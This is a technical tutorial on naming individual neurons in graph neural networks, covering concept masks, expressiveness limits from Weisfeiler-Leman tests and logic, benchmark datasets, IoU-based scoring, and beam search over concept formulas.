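# Explaining graph neural networks neuron by neuron

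## What a neuron is in a graph neural network, and why people try to name it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, where atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges, and to classify proteins, social networks and online discussions. Every node has a vector of numbers, which the network recomputes at each layer, and each position in that vector is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights used to compute these numbers, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any neuron. Neuron-level explanation methods try to find the pattern in a graph that makes a given neuron active, such as "an atom in a nitro group", and then use these descriptions to explain how the model classifies graphs.

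### One layer by hand

A GNN receives a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix holds a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix gives each node its starting vector. For a molecule, this vector often encodes only the atom's element, such as carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, with a 1 in that element's position and 0s in the rest.

Message passing then updates the vectors. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) splits one layer into three computations. The network forms a message for each pair of neighbours from their current vectors, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and combines the result with the node's old vector to get the new one.

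The common architectures differ mostly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum in which well-connected neighbours count for less. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the vectors without scaling them and feeds the sum to a small neural network. This design came from comparing GNNs with the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure for telling graphs apart. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

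Take a carbon atom with a nitro group attached: the carbon bonds to a nitrogen, and the nitrogen bonds to two oxygens. That makes four nodes and three edges. A stripped-down GIN layer adds each node's starting vector *x* to those of its neighbours, multiplies by a weight matrix *W*, and turns negative results into zero (the ReLU function):

$$h_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W\big(x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\big)\Big)$$

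Suppose the layer has two neurons, with weights (−1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) on carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The feature vectors of the nitrogen node and its neighbours add up to (1, 1, 2). Neuron 1 therefore gives −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 at that node, and neuron 2 gives 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

| Node | Sum over node and neighbours (C, N, O) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
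| Nitrogen | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| First oxygen | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Second oxygen | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

A GCN with the same weights would divide each contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbourhood sizes, counting each node as part of its own neighbourhood. Neuron 1's activations would then be 0, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.85, so it would still be active on the same three nodes.

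To classify the whole graph, the model pools the node vectors into one graph vector, a step called the readout. Here it adds them, which gives 6 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. A final layer turns the pooled values into class scores. If the class "mutagenic" has weights 0.5 and −1 on the two neurons, its score is 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 1 = 2.

A second layer would repeat the update on the new vectors, so information would travel one edge further. After *L* layers, a node's activation can depend on anything within *L* steps of it, its receptive field, but nothing beyond. The networks in this literature are small. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, mostly trained networks with three layers and 64 neurons per layer. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*,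 used three layers with 20 neurons each.

### A neuron as a yes/no property of nodes

A neuron is one position in a layer's vectors, shown as one column of the table above. It has one activation for every node, so it can be compared with any property that each node either has or lacks. The concept mask of the property "is a nitrogen or an oxygen" is its list of values on the four nodes, 0, 1, 1, 1. Counting every activation above zero as 1 turns neuron 1's column into the same list.

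The property "belongs to a nitro group" has the same mask, though, so the two names cannot be told apart on this graph. Both names fail on other molecules. In an ether, where an oxygen sits between two carbons, the sum at the oxygen is (2, 0, 1) and neuron 1 does not fire, so "nitrogen or oxygen" is wrong. In an azo bridge, where two nitrogens bond to each other and each also bonds to a carbon, the sum at each nitrogen is (1, 2, 0) and neuron 1 fires even though there is no nitro group. The neuron computes whether nitrogens and oxygens outnumber carbons among a node and its neighbours, which few chemists would put on a list of concepts to test. A name for a neuron is therefore always the best match from a particular list on particular graphs.

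The comparison comes from work on images. A unit in an image network produces an activation at each position in the picture, and a researcher can compare the strongly active area with a region that someone has labelled "lamp". In a graph, nodes take the place of positions. The graph version is easier in some ways, because there is no coarse activation map to enlarge to the picture's size, and a program can compute many concept masks directly from the graph, without human labels.

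### Explaining a prediction, a class or a unit

Most explanation methods for GNNs do not analyse neurons. They are either local, explaining one prediction, or global, describing the model's general behaviour. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, call these example-level and model-level methods and describe a trade-off between them. Local explanations are more precise, but a user may have to inspect a great many before trusting the model. Global explanations require less checking but are less precise.

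Three local methods serve as the usual baselines. GNNExplainer learns a mask over edges and node features to find a small subgraph that preserves the model's prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It trains a single network to produce edge masks for many graphs, so a new graph needs no fresh optimisation, and they measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) introduced a method of the same name that perturbs node features at random, records when the prediction changes, and fits a small Bayesian network (a diagram of conditional probabilities) to the results.

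Among global methods, XGNN uses a reinforcement-learning agent to generate a graph one edge at a time. The agent is rewarded when the model's score for a chosen class rises and the graph obeys rules such as chemical valency. The later GNNInterpreter uses numerical optimisation instead of an agent and needs no hand-written rules, according to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023).

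Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give two reasons to look inside the network instead of relying on these outside methods. They argue that masks mislead because readers tend to take everything inside the mask as a cause of the prediction, even when the same kind of node is just as common outside it. They also object that XGNN assumes one pattern per class, which is implausible for anything as varied as toxicity. Xuanyuan and colleagues add that readers have to decide for themselves what a generated graph means, whereas a neuron with a matching formula comes with a description and a score for how well the description fits.

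These arguments come from people proposing a rival method, and naming neurons has its own gaps. A neuron may match a concept closely but hardly affect the output. Training also doesn't ensure that a neuron represents something a person would recognise. Whether neurons do is an empirical question, and the first systematic evidence came from work on images.

### From image units to graph neurons

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them at the pixel level. For each unit, they kept the top 0.5% of its activations, measured how much the active area overlapped each labelled concept, and named the unit after the best match if the overlap exceeded 0.04. Because this threshold is low, they also asked people to judge the labels, but only for units that raters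 had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

They also tested whether individual units are more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the space of activations. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A network can undo such a rotation in its next step, so it loses no information or accuracy. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so in that network, at least, the original units were more meaningful than random mixtures of them. The result may not hold for graph networks, which have different layers and far fewer neurons.

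A single word often describes a unit badly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched over formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They found that one unit Network Dissection labels "bullring" detects sports fields in general, except football fields. Across the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, which still leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. After inspecting 128 neurons by hand, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

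Their second experiment gives perhaps the best practical reason for naming neurons, which is that a clear name can reveal a shortcut as easily as a sound rule. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they found neurons tied to crude word cues, including one that fired for "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula fitted a neuron in this model, the less accurate the model was on the inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the image model, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

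Xuanyuan and colleagues (AAAI 2023) applied the formula search to graphs. They replaced image labels with properties such as a node's element, its number of neighbours and its neighbours' elements. They reported neurons that match nitro groups and carbon rings in molecules.

A second line of work, which comes out of data mining, began separately in Lyon in 2021 with *On GNN explanability with activation patterns* and continued in the longer paper by Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues. Its method, INSIDE-GNN, first finds sets of neurons that are active together and associated with one class, then looks for what the nodes that activate them have in common, so it doesn't need a list of concepts to start from.

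Research on images has since turned to how reliable the labels are. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces Mu and Andreas's approximate search with one that provably finds the best formula. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) observes that some neurons are redundant or suggest misleading concepts, so it tests whether each proposed concept activates the neuron. For graphs, *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) instead builds the concepts into the model, which leaves less to interpret afterwards.

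### The datasets

The same nine datasets recur throughout the experiments. Each asks the model to put a whole graph into one of two classes.

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average edges | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 19.8 | atoms | mutagenic or not |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 30.8 | atoms | mutagenic or not |
| AIDS | 2,000 | 15.7 | 16.2 | atoms | active against HIV or not |
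| BBBP | 2,039 | 24.1 | 26.0 | atoms | crosses the blood–brain barrier or not |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 | 72.8 | helices, sheets and turns | enzyme or not |
| DD | 1,178 | 268 | 676 | amino acids | enzyme or not |
| IMDB-Binary | 1,000 | 19.8 | 96.5 | actors | action or romance |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 | 429.6 | 497.8 | users | question-and-answer or discussion |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 25 | 25.5 | unlabelled | "house" or five-node cycle |

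The sizes for MUTAG, PROTEINS, IMDB-Binary and Reddit-Binary come from *Rep the Set* (2019). The others come from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, who count each edge twice, so the table halves their edge counts. They used 1,640 of the BBBP molecules and 1,168 of the DD proteins; *GraphPPD* (2025) gives the full counts.

Two of the dataset names cause confusion. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use "MUTAG" for Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules. The true MUTAG has 188 molecules, all of them nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate its classes, even if a neuron detects it perfectly. The three node types in PROTEINS are stretches of folded chain, as *Shift Aggregate Extract Networks* (2017) explains, although Xuanyuan and colleagues describe them as amino acids.

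BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset. Luo and colleagues generated random Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes collect many of the edges, and attached either a five-node cycle or a five-node "house", a square with a roof. The attached shape determines the class, so the correct explanation is known in advance. (Luo and colleagues report 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table; Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used 1,000.) For the real datasets, the correct explanation is not known in advance, and the models trained on them are not always good. On DD, the GNN that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set out to explain reached 93% accuracy on its training graphs and 69% on the test graphs, so some of what its neurons detect may be chance patterns in the training set.

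### The steps of the task

Starting from a trained network and a set of graphs, the work runs as follows.

1. Choose the concepts to test, keeping to what a neuron at that layer could detect.
2. Score each concept against each neuron's activations, and search for the formula that fits best.
3. Weigh the named neurons by their effect on the class scores, and assemble an explanation of each class.
4. Check whether a concept sits in one neuron or several neurons share it.
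5. Look for groups of neurons that fire together.
6. Describe what activates each group as a subgraph that a person can inspect.
7. Adapt the search where graphs are too large or too dense for it.
8. Test the explanation against the model, for instance by deleting the subgraph and seeing whether the prediction changes.

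## Choosing the concepts to test, and what a neuron is able to detect

The search for a neuron's meaning starts from a list of base concepts, which are elementary properties that each node has or lacks. A beam search then combines these concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeping only the best few formulas at each length. The search can only return descriptions built from the listed concepts, and if the list includes a concept that the network can't compute, the search may return a description that the network can't compute either. Writing a good list therefore takes some knowledge of both the graphs and what message passing can do.

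### The vocabulary

Xuanyuan and colleagues built their lists of concepts from eight forms. They wanted concepts that a non-expert could follow, which they judged by whether someone who knows only the description could predict which nodes of any graph satisfy it. The last column of the table below gives how many steps information must travel before a node's vector can reflect the concept.

| Concept | True of a node when | Steps |
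|---|---|---|
| is(A) | its type is A | 0 |
| next-to(A, B, …) | its neighbours include all the listed types | 1 |
| nb-next-to(A, B, …) | it has a neighbour whose own neighbours include all the listed types | 2 |
| degree-is(X) | it has exactly X neighbours | 1 |
| degree-greater(X) | it has more than X neighbours | 1 |
| nb-degree-is(X) | it has a neighbour with exactly X neighbours | 2 |
| nb-degree-equal(X, Y) | at least X of its neighbours have exactly Y neighbours | 2 |
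| nb-degree-greater(X, Y) | at least X of its neighbours have more than Y neighbours | 2 |

Repeating a type sets a minimum count, so next-to(O, O) means at least two oxygen neighbours. The nitrogen of a nitro group is therefore written as "is(N) AND next-to(O, O)".

The definition of nb-next-to(A) counts a node among its neighbours' neighbours, so every node of type A that has any neighbour satisfies the concept, even if there is no other A nearby. In nb-degree-greater, the numbers may be in the wrong order. One list runs from (30, 1) to (30, 5), which by the published definition means at least 30 neighbours of degree above one, above two and so on. "One to five neighbours of degree above 30" would make more sense. Anyone reusing these concepts may want to check the order in the code.

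The lists differ a lot between datasets. The MUTAG list has the seven elements found in the molecules, the same elements as neighbours, a few repeats such as next-to(O, O), and exact degrees from one to four. Exact degrees suit atoms because atoms form only a few bonds. The actors in IMDB-Binary and the users in Reddit-Binary have no types, so their lists contain only degrees, mostly as thresholds up to 99. The Reddit list also includes having neighbours with exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 neighbours (or, if the order is reversed, having exactly that many neighbours of degree one). These concepts help describe question-and-answer threads, where a few users reply to many others.

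Someone has to choose all this before the search begins, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, only the PROTEINS list includes the form nb-next-to, so formulas built from the MUTAG list cannot exactly express "oxygen of a nitro group", which means an oxygen whose nitrogen neighbour has two oxygen neighbours. The nearest formula is "is(O) AND next-to(N) AND nb-degree-is(3)", an oxygen bonded to a nitrogen with three neighbours. This fits nitro groups, but also the oxygen in pyridine N-oxide, whose nitrogen has two carbon neighbours and only one oxygen.

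### Matching concepts to layers

A neuron in the first layer cannot detect a two-step concept, because the concept extends beyond the neuron's receptive field. If such a concept scores well for that neuron, the neuron is responding to something nearer that tends to occur with the concept.

Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT doesn't let them describe more distant atoms. Every formula built from the MUTAG list covers atoms at most two steps away, while neurons in the last of that network's three layers depend on atoms up to three steps away. The PROTEINS network has only two layers, so its neurons depend on nodes at most two steps away, and its list covers that distance.

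Some models use information from slightly further away in the graph than their number of layers suggests. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, notes that a GCN also uses the degrees of neighbouring nodes, which depend on edges one step further out. When nodes have no features, researchers often use each node's degree as its starting vector, so the network doesn't need a layer to count neighbours.

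### Nodes that no neuron can tell apart

More layers would not remove every limit, because message passing does not record which node each piece of information came from. A neuron's activation at layer *L* can depend only on a tree unfolded from the graph, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them (including the original node again), and so on for *L* levels. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a computation tree. If two nodes have matching trees, their starting vectors match and so do those of their neighbours, so the first layer computes the same result for both. The same argument applies at each later layer, so every neuron at layer *L* has the same activation on both nodes.

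The Weisfeiler-Leman test (also spelled Weisfeiler-Lehman) makes this comparison without drawing the trees. In its basic version it works as follows.

1. Give each node a colour that depends only on its starting features.
2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. Nodes get the same new colour only if they agree on all of this.
3. Compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the counts differ, the graphs are different.
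4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the colours stop splitting. If the counts still agree, the graphs may or may not be the same.

Each round of the test corresponds to one layer of the network. Two groups, led by Morris and by Xu, proved in 2019 that no message-passing network can distinguish two nodes if the test gives them the same colour.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon of six carbon atoms and another is two separate triangles of three carbon atoms each. All twelve atoms start with the same colour, and each has two neighbours of that colour, so the atoms never get different colours. The toy layer from the previous section also gives the same result for both graphs. At every atom, the features of the atom and its two neighbours add up to (3, 0, 0). Neuron 1, with weights (−1, 1, 1), gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Neuron 2, with weights (1, 0, −1), gives 3. In both graphs, pooling gives 0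 for neuron 1 and 18 for neuron 2, so the "mutagenic" score is 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 18 = −18. Other weights would change these numbers equally in both graphs. No neuron in such a network can compute "is in a triangle" or "is in a ring of six".

*Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this example, two rings of length *L* against one of length 2*L*. Connected molecules can cause the same problem. Sato's example is decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have ten carbons. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings linked by a bond. The test splits the carbons of each molecule into the same three groups: two carbons with three carbon neighbours, four carbons next to those, and four further away. A neuron therefore can't tell a five-membered ring from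 a six-membered one here, even though both molecules are real and neither is a regular graph (one whose nodes all have the same degree).

Such pairs are rare in some settings. According to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), the test identifies almost all large random graphs, though it can never separate two regular graphs of the same size and degree. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) computed the share of graphs that the test identifies in commonly used datasets, along with the highest accuracy that a message-passing network could reach on them, and concluded that the test's expressiveness is almost always enough. This is more reassuring for someone who only wants accurate predictions than for someone naming neurons, because a network can recognise every molecule in a dataset by its side groups without computing whether any atom is in a ring.

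### What counting neighbours can express

Logic gives a more exact account of what a neuron can detect. A formula in graded modal logic is true or false at a node. The simplest formulas name a feature of the node, such as "is oxygen". Others are built from simpler formulas with NOT, AND and OR, or state that at least *k* neighbours satisfy a formula φ, written ◇<sup>≥k</sup>φ. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the depth of a formula as the greatest number of such neighbour statements nested inside one another.

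All the base concepts in the table translate into this logic. For example, next-to(O, O) is ◇<sup>≥2</sup>O, and degree-is(2) means that a node has at least two neighbours but not at least three. The concept nb-next-to(A) is ◇<sup>≥1</sup>◇<sup>≥1</sup>A, which has depth two, matching the number of steps in the table.

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) proved that a message-passing network can compute a first-order property of nodes on all graphs if and only if graded modal logic can express it. A first-order property is one that can be stated by a formula about features and edges, which may also refer to "some node" or "every node". Being in a triangle is such a property, since it means having two neighbours that are neighbours of each other. But nodes in the hexagon and nodes in the triangles satisfy exactly the same graded modal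 formulas, so no message-passing network can compute this property on all graphs.

Their proof that networks can compute every graded modal formula gives each part of the formula its own neuron. For the nitro nitrogen, one neuron can detect "at least two oxygen neighbours" and a second, one layer later, can add "is nitrogen":

$$a_v = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u^{\mathrm{O}} - 1\Big), \qquad b_v = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_v^{\mathrm{N}} + a_v - 1\big)$$

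Here *x*<sup>O</sup> is 1 for oxygen atoms and 0 otherwise, *x*<sup>N</sup> is 1 for nitrogen atoms and 0 otherwise, and clip turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. At the nitrogen of a nitro group, *a* = clip(2 − 1) = 1 and *b* = clip(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. At the carbon and the two oxygens, both neurons give 0. This shows that suitable weights exist, but training may well find others that spread the same property over several neurons or only approximate it.

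The result also rules out facts about distant parts of the graph, such as "some atom in this molecule is chlorine". Barceló and colleagues show that a network can use these facts if every layer also pools the whole graph. Xuanyuan and colleagues' networks pool only once, after the last layer, so none of their neurons can depend on such facts.

The concepts a network can detect also depend on how it aggregates over neighbours. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, show that a network that takes the maximum over neighbours can compute only formulas with *k* = 1. It can detect next-to(O) but can't tell one oxygen neighbour from two. Networks that count equal neighbours only up to some cap can compute exactly the formulas of graded modal logic. A network that averages can detect "at least half of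 the neighbours are red" but not "at least three are", as Lutz explains in *The Logical Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*.

This affects the social datasets in particular. If all nodes start with the same vector, averaging over a node's neighbours gives that vector again, however many neighbours there are. The attention weights of a GAT add up to one, so a GAT without degree features also gives every user on Reddit the same activations. Testing degree-greater(10) on its neurons would be pointless. Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, studied four standard models and found that some gave all nodes identical vectors, while others produced vectors linked to the number of walks from each node.

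Networks that add over neighbours can compute properties that graded modal logic cannot express, because they can compare counts of any size. Lutz's example is "at least twice as many green neighbours as red ones". Neuron 1 of the toy layer makes such a comparison when it weighs nitrogens and oxygens against carbons. If no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, however, a formula can list all the cases, and Lutz states that sum-based ReLU networks then compute exactly the graded modal properties. So for molecules, every yes/no property that such a neuron computes has an exact formula, though it may be far too long to read. Lutz also reports a 2024 case study that looked for simple formulas, without NOT or counting, that would guarantee a network's positive classification, and found none, even where the dataset supported such a rule.

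### Walks, substructures and ring detectors

A network's arithmetic shows why rings are a problem. Geerts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2022), in *On the expressive power of message-passing neural networks*, reduce message passing to three operations, namely adding up a value over the neighbours, taking weighted sums plus a constant, and applying an activation function such as ReLU. Without the activation function, Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions*, a neuron after *n* rounds of neighbour sums can only have the form

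$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\Big(c_i\,w_i(v) + \sum_j c_{ij}\,s_{ij}(v)\Big)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) is the number of walks of *i* steps from node *v*, *s<sub>ij</sub>*(*v*) adds up feature *j* over the nodes where those walks end, and the *c*'s are fixed numbers. ReLU lets a network compute much more, including the AND and NOT of logic.

A walk may revisit an atom. In the nitro fragment, two of the three two-step walks from the carbon end at an oxygen. So do two of the three from either oxygen, since one of them returns to its start. In both the hexagon and the triangles, every atom has eight three-step walks. Two of the eight return to the starting atom in a triangle, and none do in the hexagon. The sum is still the same in both graphs, because all the end points have the same features and so contribute the same numbers. ReLU therefore receives the same input in both graphs and can't distinguish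 them.

The same limit applies to counting larger patterns. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that message passing can count stars, in which several nodes are attached to a central one, but cannot count "induced" copies of any connected pattern of three or more nodes. A copy is induced if its nodes have no edges between them beyond those in the pattern. The hexagon and the pair of triangles both contain six two-leaf stars, one centred on each atom. All six are induced in the hexagon, but none are in the triangles, because an extra edge joins each star's two leaves. A network can compute the number of stars from the degrees, but it cannot detect the extra edge.

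In one of the best-known results in this literature, Xuanyuan and colleagues call neuron 0 of their MUTAG model a carbon ring detector. But the list of concepts for MUTAG has no ring concept, so any formula for the neuron can contain only elements, neighbours and degrees. The molecules in MUTAG are aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so a carbon bonded to two other carbons is very likely to be in a ring, and a neuron that detects such carbons will activate on the rings.

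The two readings differ on a seven-carbon chain, the skeleton of heptane. The middle carbon has three carbons on each side, so within three steps its surroundings look the same as those of an atom in a bare six-carbon ring. A three-layer GIN that receives only elements and bonds must therefore give neuron 0 the same activation on both atoms. This makes "carbon surrounded by carbons" a safer name than "carbon ring". The same caution applies to probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as ring membership from many neurons at once, because they can also succeed by using a feature that correlates with rings.

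*Path-Augmented Graph Transformer Network* (2019) tested whether a graph convolutional network could distinguish pairs of atoms in the same ring from pairs in different rings. The test used five pairs of each kind from each of 5,769 molecules with at least two rings. The network did not separate them perfectly. This task is harder than deciding whether a single atom belongs to any ring, so the result doesn't show how well a network can do that from correlated features.

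Ring concepts are worth testing in some other architectures. Huang and colleagues propose I²-GNNs, which extract the neighbourhood of each node, mark the node and one of its neighbours, run message passing, and repeat this for every neighbour. The marks let the network detect when a walk has returned to its starting point, and they prove that it can count the rings of three to six atoms that pass through a node. Models that mark only the central node can count rings of three and four atoms but not five. A simpler way to make rings detectable is to supply ring membership as an input feature. Lutz notes that, in logical terms, added structural features of this kind act as extra basic properties.

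### A list that is neither too poor nor too rich

It makes sense to start with the model's input. If it gives only elements and bonds, without bond types, a neuron can't detect "double bond", although double bonds may correlate with a concept it does detect. The aggregation (counts for sums, presence for maxima, fractions for averages) and the number of steps up to the neuron's layer limit the concepts further. Domain knowledge can then guide the choice among those that remain. A chemist might add "oxygen of a nitro group" as a single concept, since the network can compute it in two layers and the search would otherwise have to assemble it from parts that the MUTAG list lacks.

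A longer list of concepts isn't always better, because more candidates produce more matches by chance. With fifty degree thresholds, as in the IMDB-Binary list, almost any neuron whose activation rises with degree will closely match one of them. It also helps to remove, or at least group, concepts that have the same mask on every available graph, because their scores will be identical.

A missing concept can lower the score, but the loss may be small enough to overlook. A simple overlap score divides the number of nodes where the neuron is active and the concept is true by the number where at least one of these holds. We can compute it for neuron 1 on the three fragments from the previous section, pooled: a nitro group with its carbon, an ether, and an azo bridge. The neuron is active on five atoms, three in the nitro group and two in the azo bridge.

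| Best concept on the list | Atoms in common | Atoms in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| belongs to a nitro group | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| is nitrogen or oxygen | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| nitrogens and oxygens outnumber carbons among the atom and its neighbours | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

If the list had only the first concept, the neuron would look like a rough nitro detector. With the second, a score of 0.83 would probably convince most readers that they knew what the neuron detects. All three concepts would get a perfect score if they were tested on the nitro fragment alone.

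The atoms where the formula and the neuron disagree are more informative than the score. For the second concept, they disagree only on the oxygen in the ether. This oxygen has two carbon neighbours, which suggests that the list needs a concept that compares counts.

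## Scoring concepts against a neuron and searching for the best one

The overlap score in the last example doesn't depend on how strongly the neuron fires, so an atom with an activation of 2 counts the same as one with 0.01. Xuanyuan and colleagues multiply the overlap by the share of the neuron's activation that falls on the concept's nodes. They then search for the formula with the highest product.

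### From activations to a score

For one neuron and one candidate concept, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Run every graph through the network and record the neuron's activation at each node.
2. Choose a threshold. Nodes with a higher activation count as firing.
3. In each graph, compute the overlap score from before, usually called intersection over union (IoU).
4. Multiply the IoU by the share of the graph's total activation that lies on nodes satisfying the concept.
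5. Average the products over all graphs.
6. Repeat with other thresholds and keep the highest average.

As a formula, the score of concept *C* for neuron *k* is

$$\mathrm{score}(C,k)=\max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G\in D}\frac{|C_G\cap M_G^{\tau}|}{|C_G\cup M_G^{\tau}|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in C_G}h_i}{\sum_{i\in G}h_i}$$

where *D* is the set of graphs, *C<sub>G</sub>* contains the nodes of graph *G* that satisfy the concept, *M<sub>G</sub><sup>τ</sup>* contains the nodes with activations above the threshold *τ*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's activation at node *i*. The score lies between 0 and 1 as long as no activation is negative, which ReLU ensures.

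The published equations differ from the formula above. They put a minus sign in front of the product and then select the concept with the highest value, which, taken literally, would be the concept that fits worst. The pseudocode in the appendix takes the highest value over thresholds, which only makes sense for a positive score. The published equations also use thresholded activations in the numerator of the second fraction. If these are ones and zeros, the score could exceed 1, so the formula above follows the paper's wording, "total activations within the concept mask".

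For example, a neuron might have activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0 on the six nodes of a graph. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires on nodes 1 and 2. A concept true of nodes 1 to 3 shares two nodes with the neuron, and their union has three, so the IoU is 2/3. The concept's nodes account for 1.7 of the total activation of 1.8, so the score is 2/3 × 1.7/1.8, or about 0.63. If the search adds a condition that excludes node 3, the IoU rises to 1 and the score to about 0.94. The score stays below 1 because the neuron is slightly active on node 5, where the concept is false.

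| Concept true of nodes | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.85 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 1, 2 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The third row shows why the score needs its second factor. At a threshold of 0.85 only node 1 fires, so a concept true of node 1 alone has a perfect IoU. A search that could raise the threshold freely would find such perfect matches for many neurons. The second factor lowers the score here to 0.50, because node 1 holds only half of the activation.

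### Beam search

Suppose the list has 30 base concepts, roughly as many as the one for MUTAG. With their negations, that makes 60 building blocks. A formula of length five contains five blocks and four operators, each AND or OR, so there are 60<sup>5</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup>, or about 12 billion, ways to write one. Many are equivalent, but far too many remain to score for every neuron. Xuanyuan and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps only the ten best formulas at each length and extends them by one block at a time.

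```
blocks = all base concepts and their negations
beam   = the 10 blocks with the highest scores
best   = the top block

for each length from 2 to 5:
    candidates = empty list
    for each formula F in beam:
        for each block B in blocks:
            add (F AND B) and (F OR B) to candidates
    score every candidate
    beam = the 10 candidates with the highest scores
    if the top candidate scores higher than best:
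        best = the top candidate

return best and its score
```

Each step scores 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 candidates. The whole search scores 60 + 4 × 1,200 = 4,860 formulas for each neuron, and a graphics card can process many of them at once.

Since each new block goes on the end, the search can write "(A AND B) OR C" but not "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". If the four concepts are independent, no chain of this kind expresses the second formula, however long it gets. The last block in such a chain is either attached with OR, in which case it must be enough by itself to make the formula true, or with AND, in which case the formula can never be true without it. None of A, B, C and D meets either condition. A neuron that detects "nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours, or carbon with a chlorine neighbour" may therefore get an incomplete description unless one of the two halves is on the list as a base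 concept. (The appendix's pseudocode joins formulas in the beam with each other, which would allow this, but its text describes the version given here.)

### What a beam can miss

A concept that describes a neuron poorly by itself can describe it perfectly when combined with another. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 4 atoms out of 28. Concept A is true of these four and 12 others, and concept B is true of the same four and the remaining 12. Concept C is true of only three of the four.

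| Formula | IoU | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/16 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 4/16 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.56 |
| A AND B | 4/4 | 1 | 1.00 |

A beam of width one keeps C and drops A and B. "C AND A" selects the same three atoms as C, and "C OR A" selects the same 16 atoms as A, so neither improves on 0.56. Combining C with B doesn't improve on it either. Allowing a third block would not help, because the search has already discarded "C OR A" for its low score and can't reach "(C OR A) AND B", which fits perfectly.

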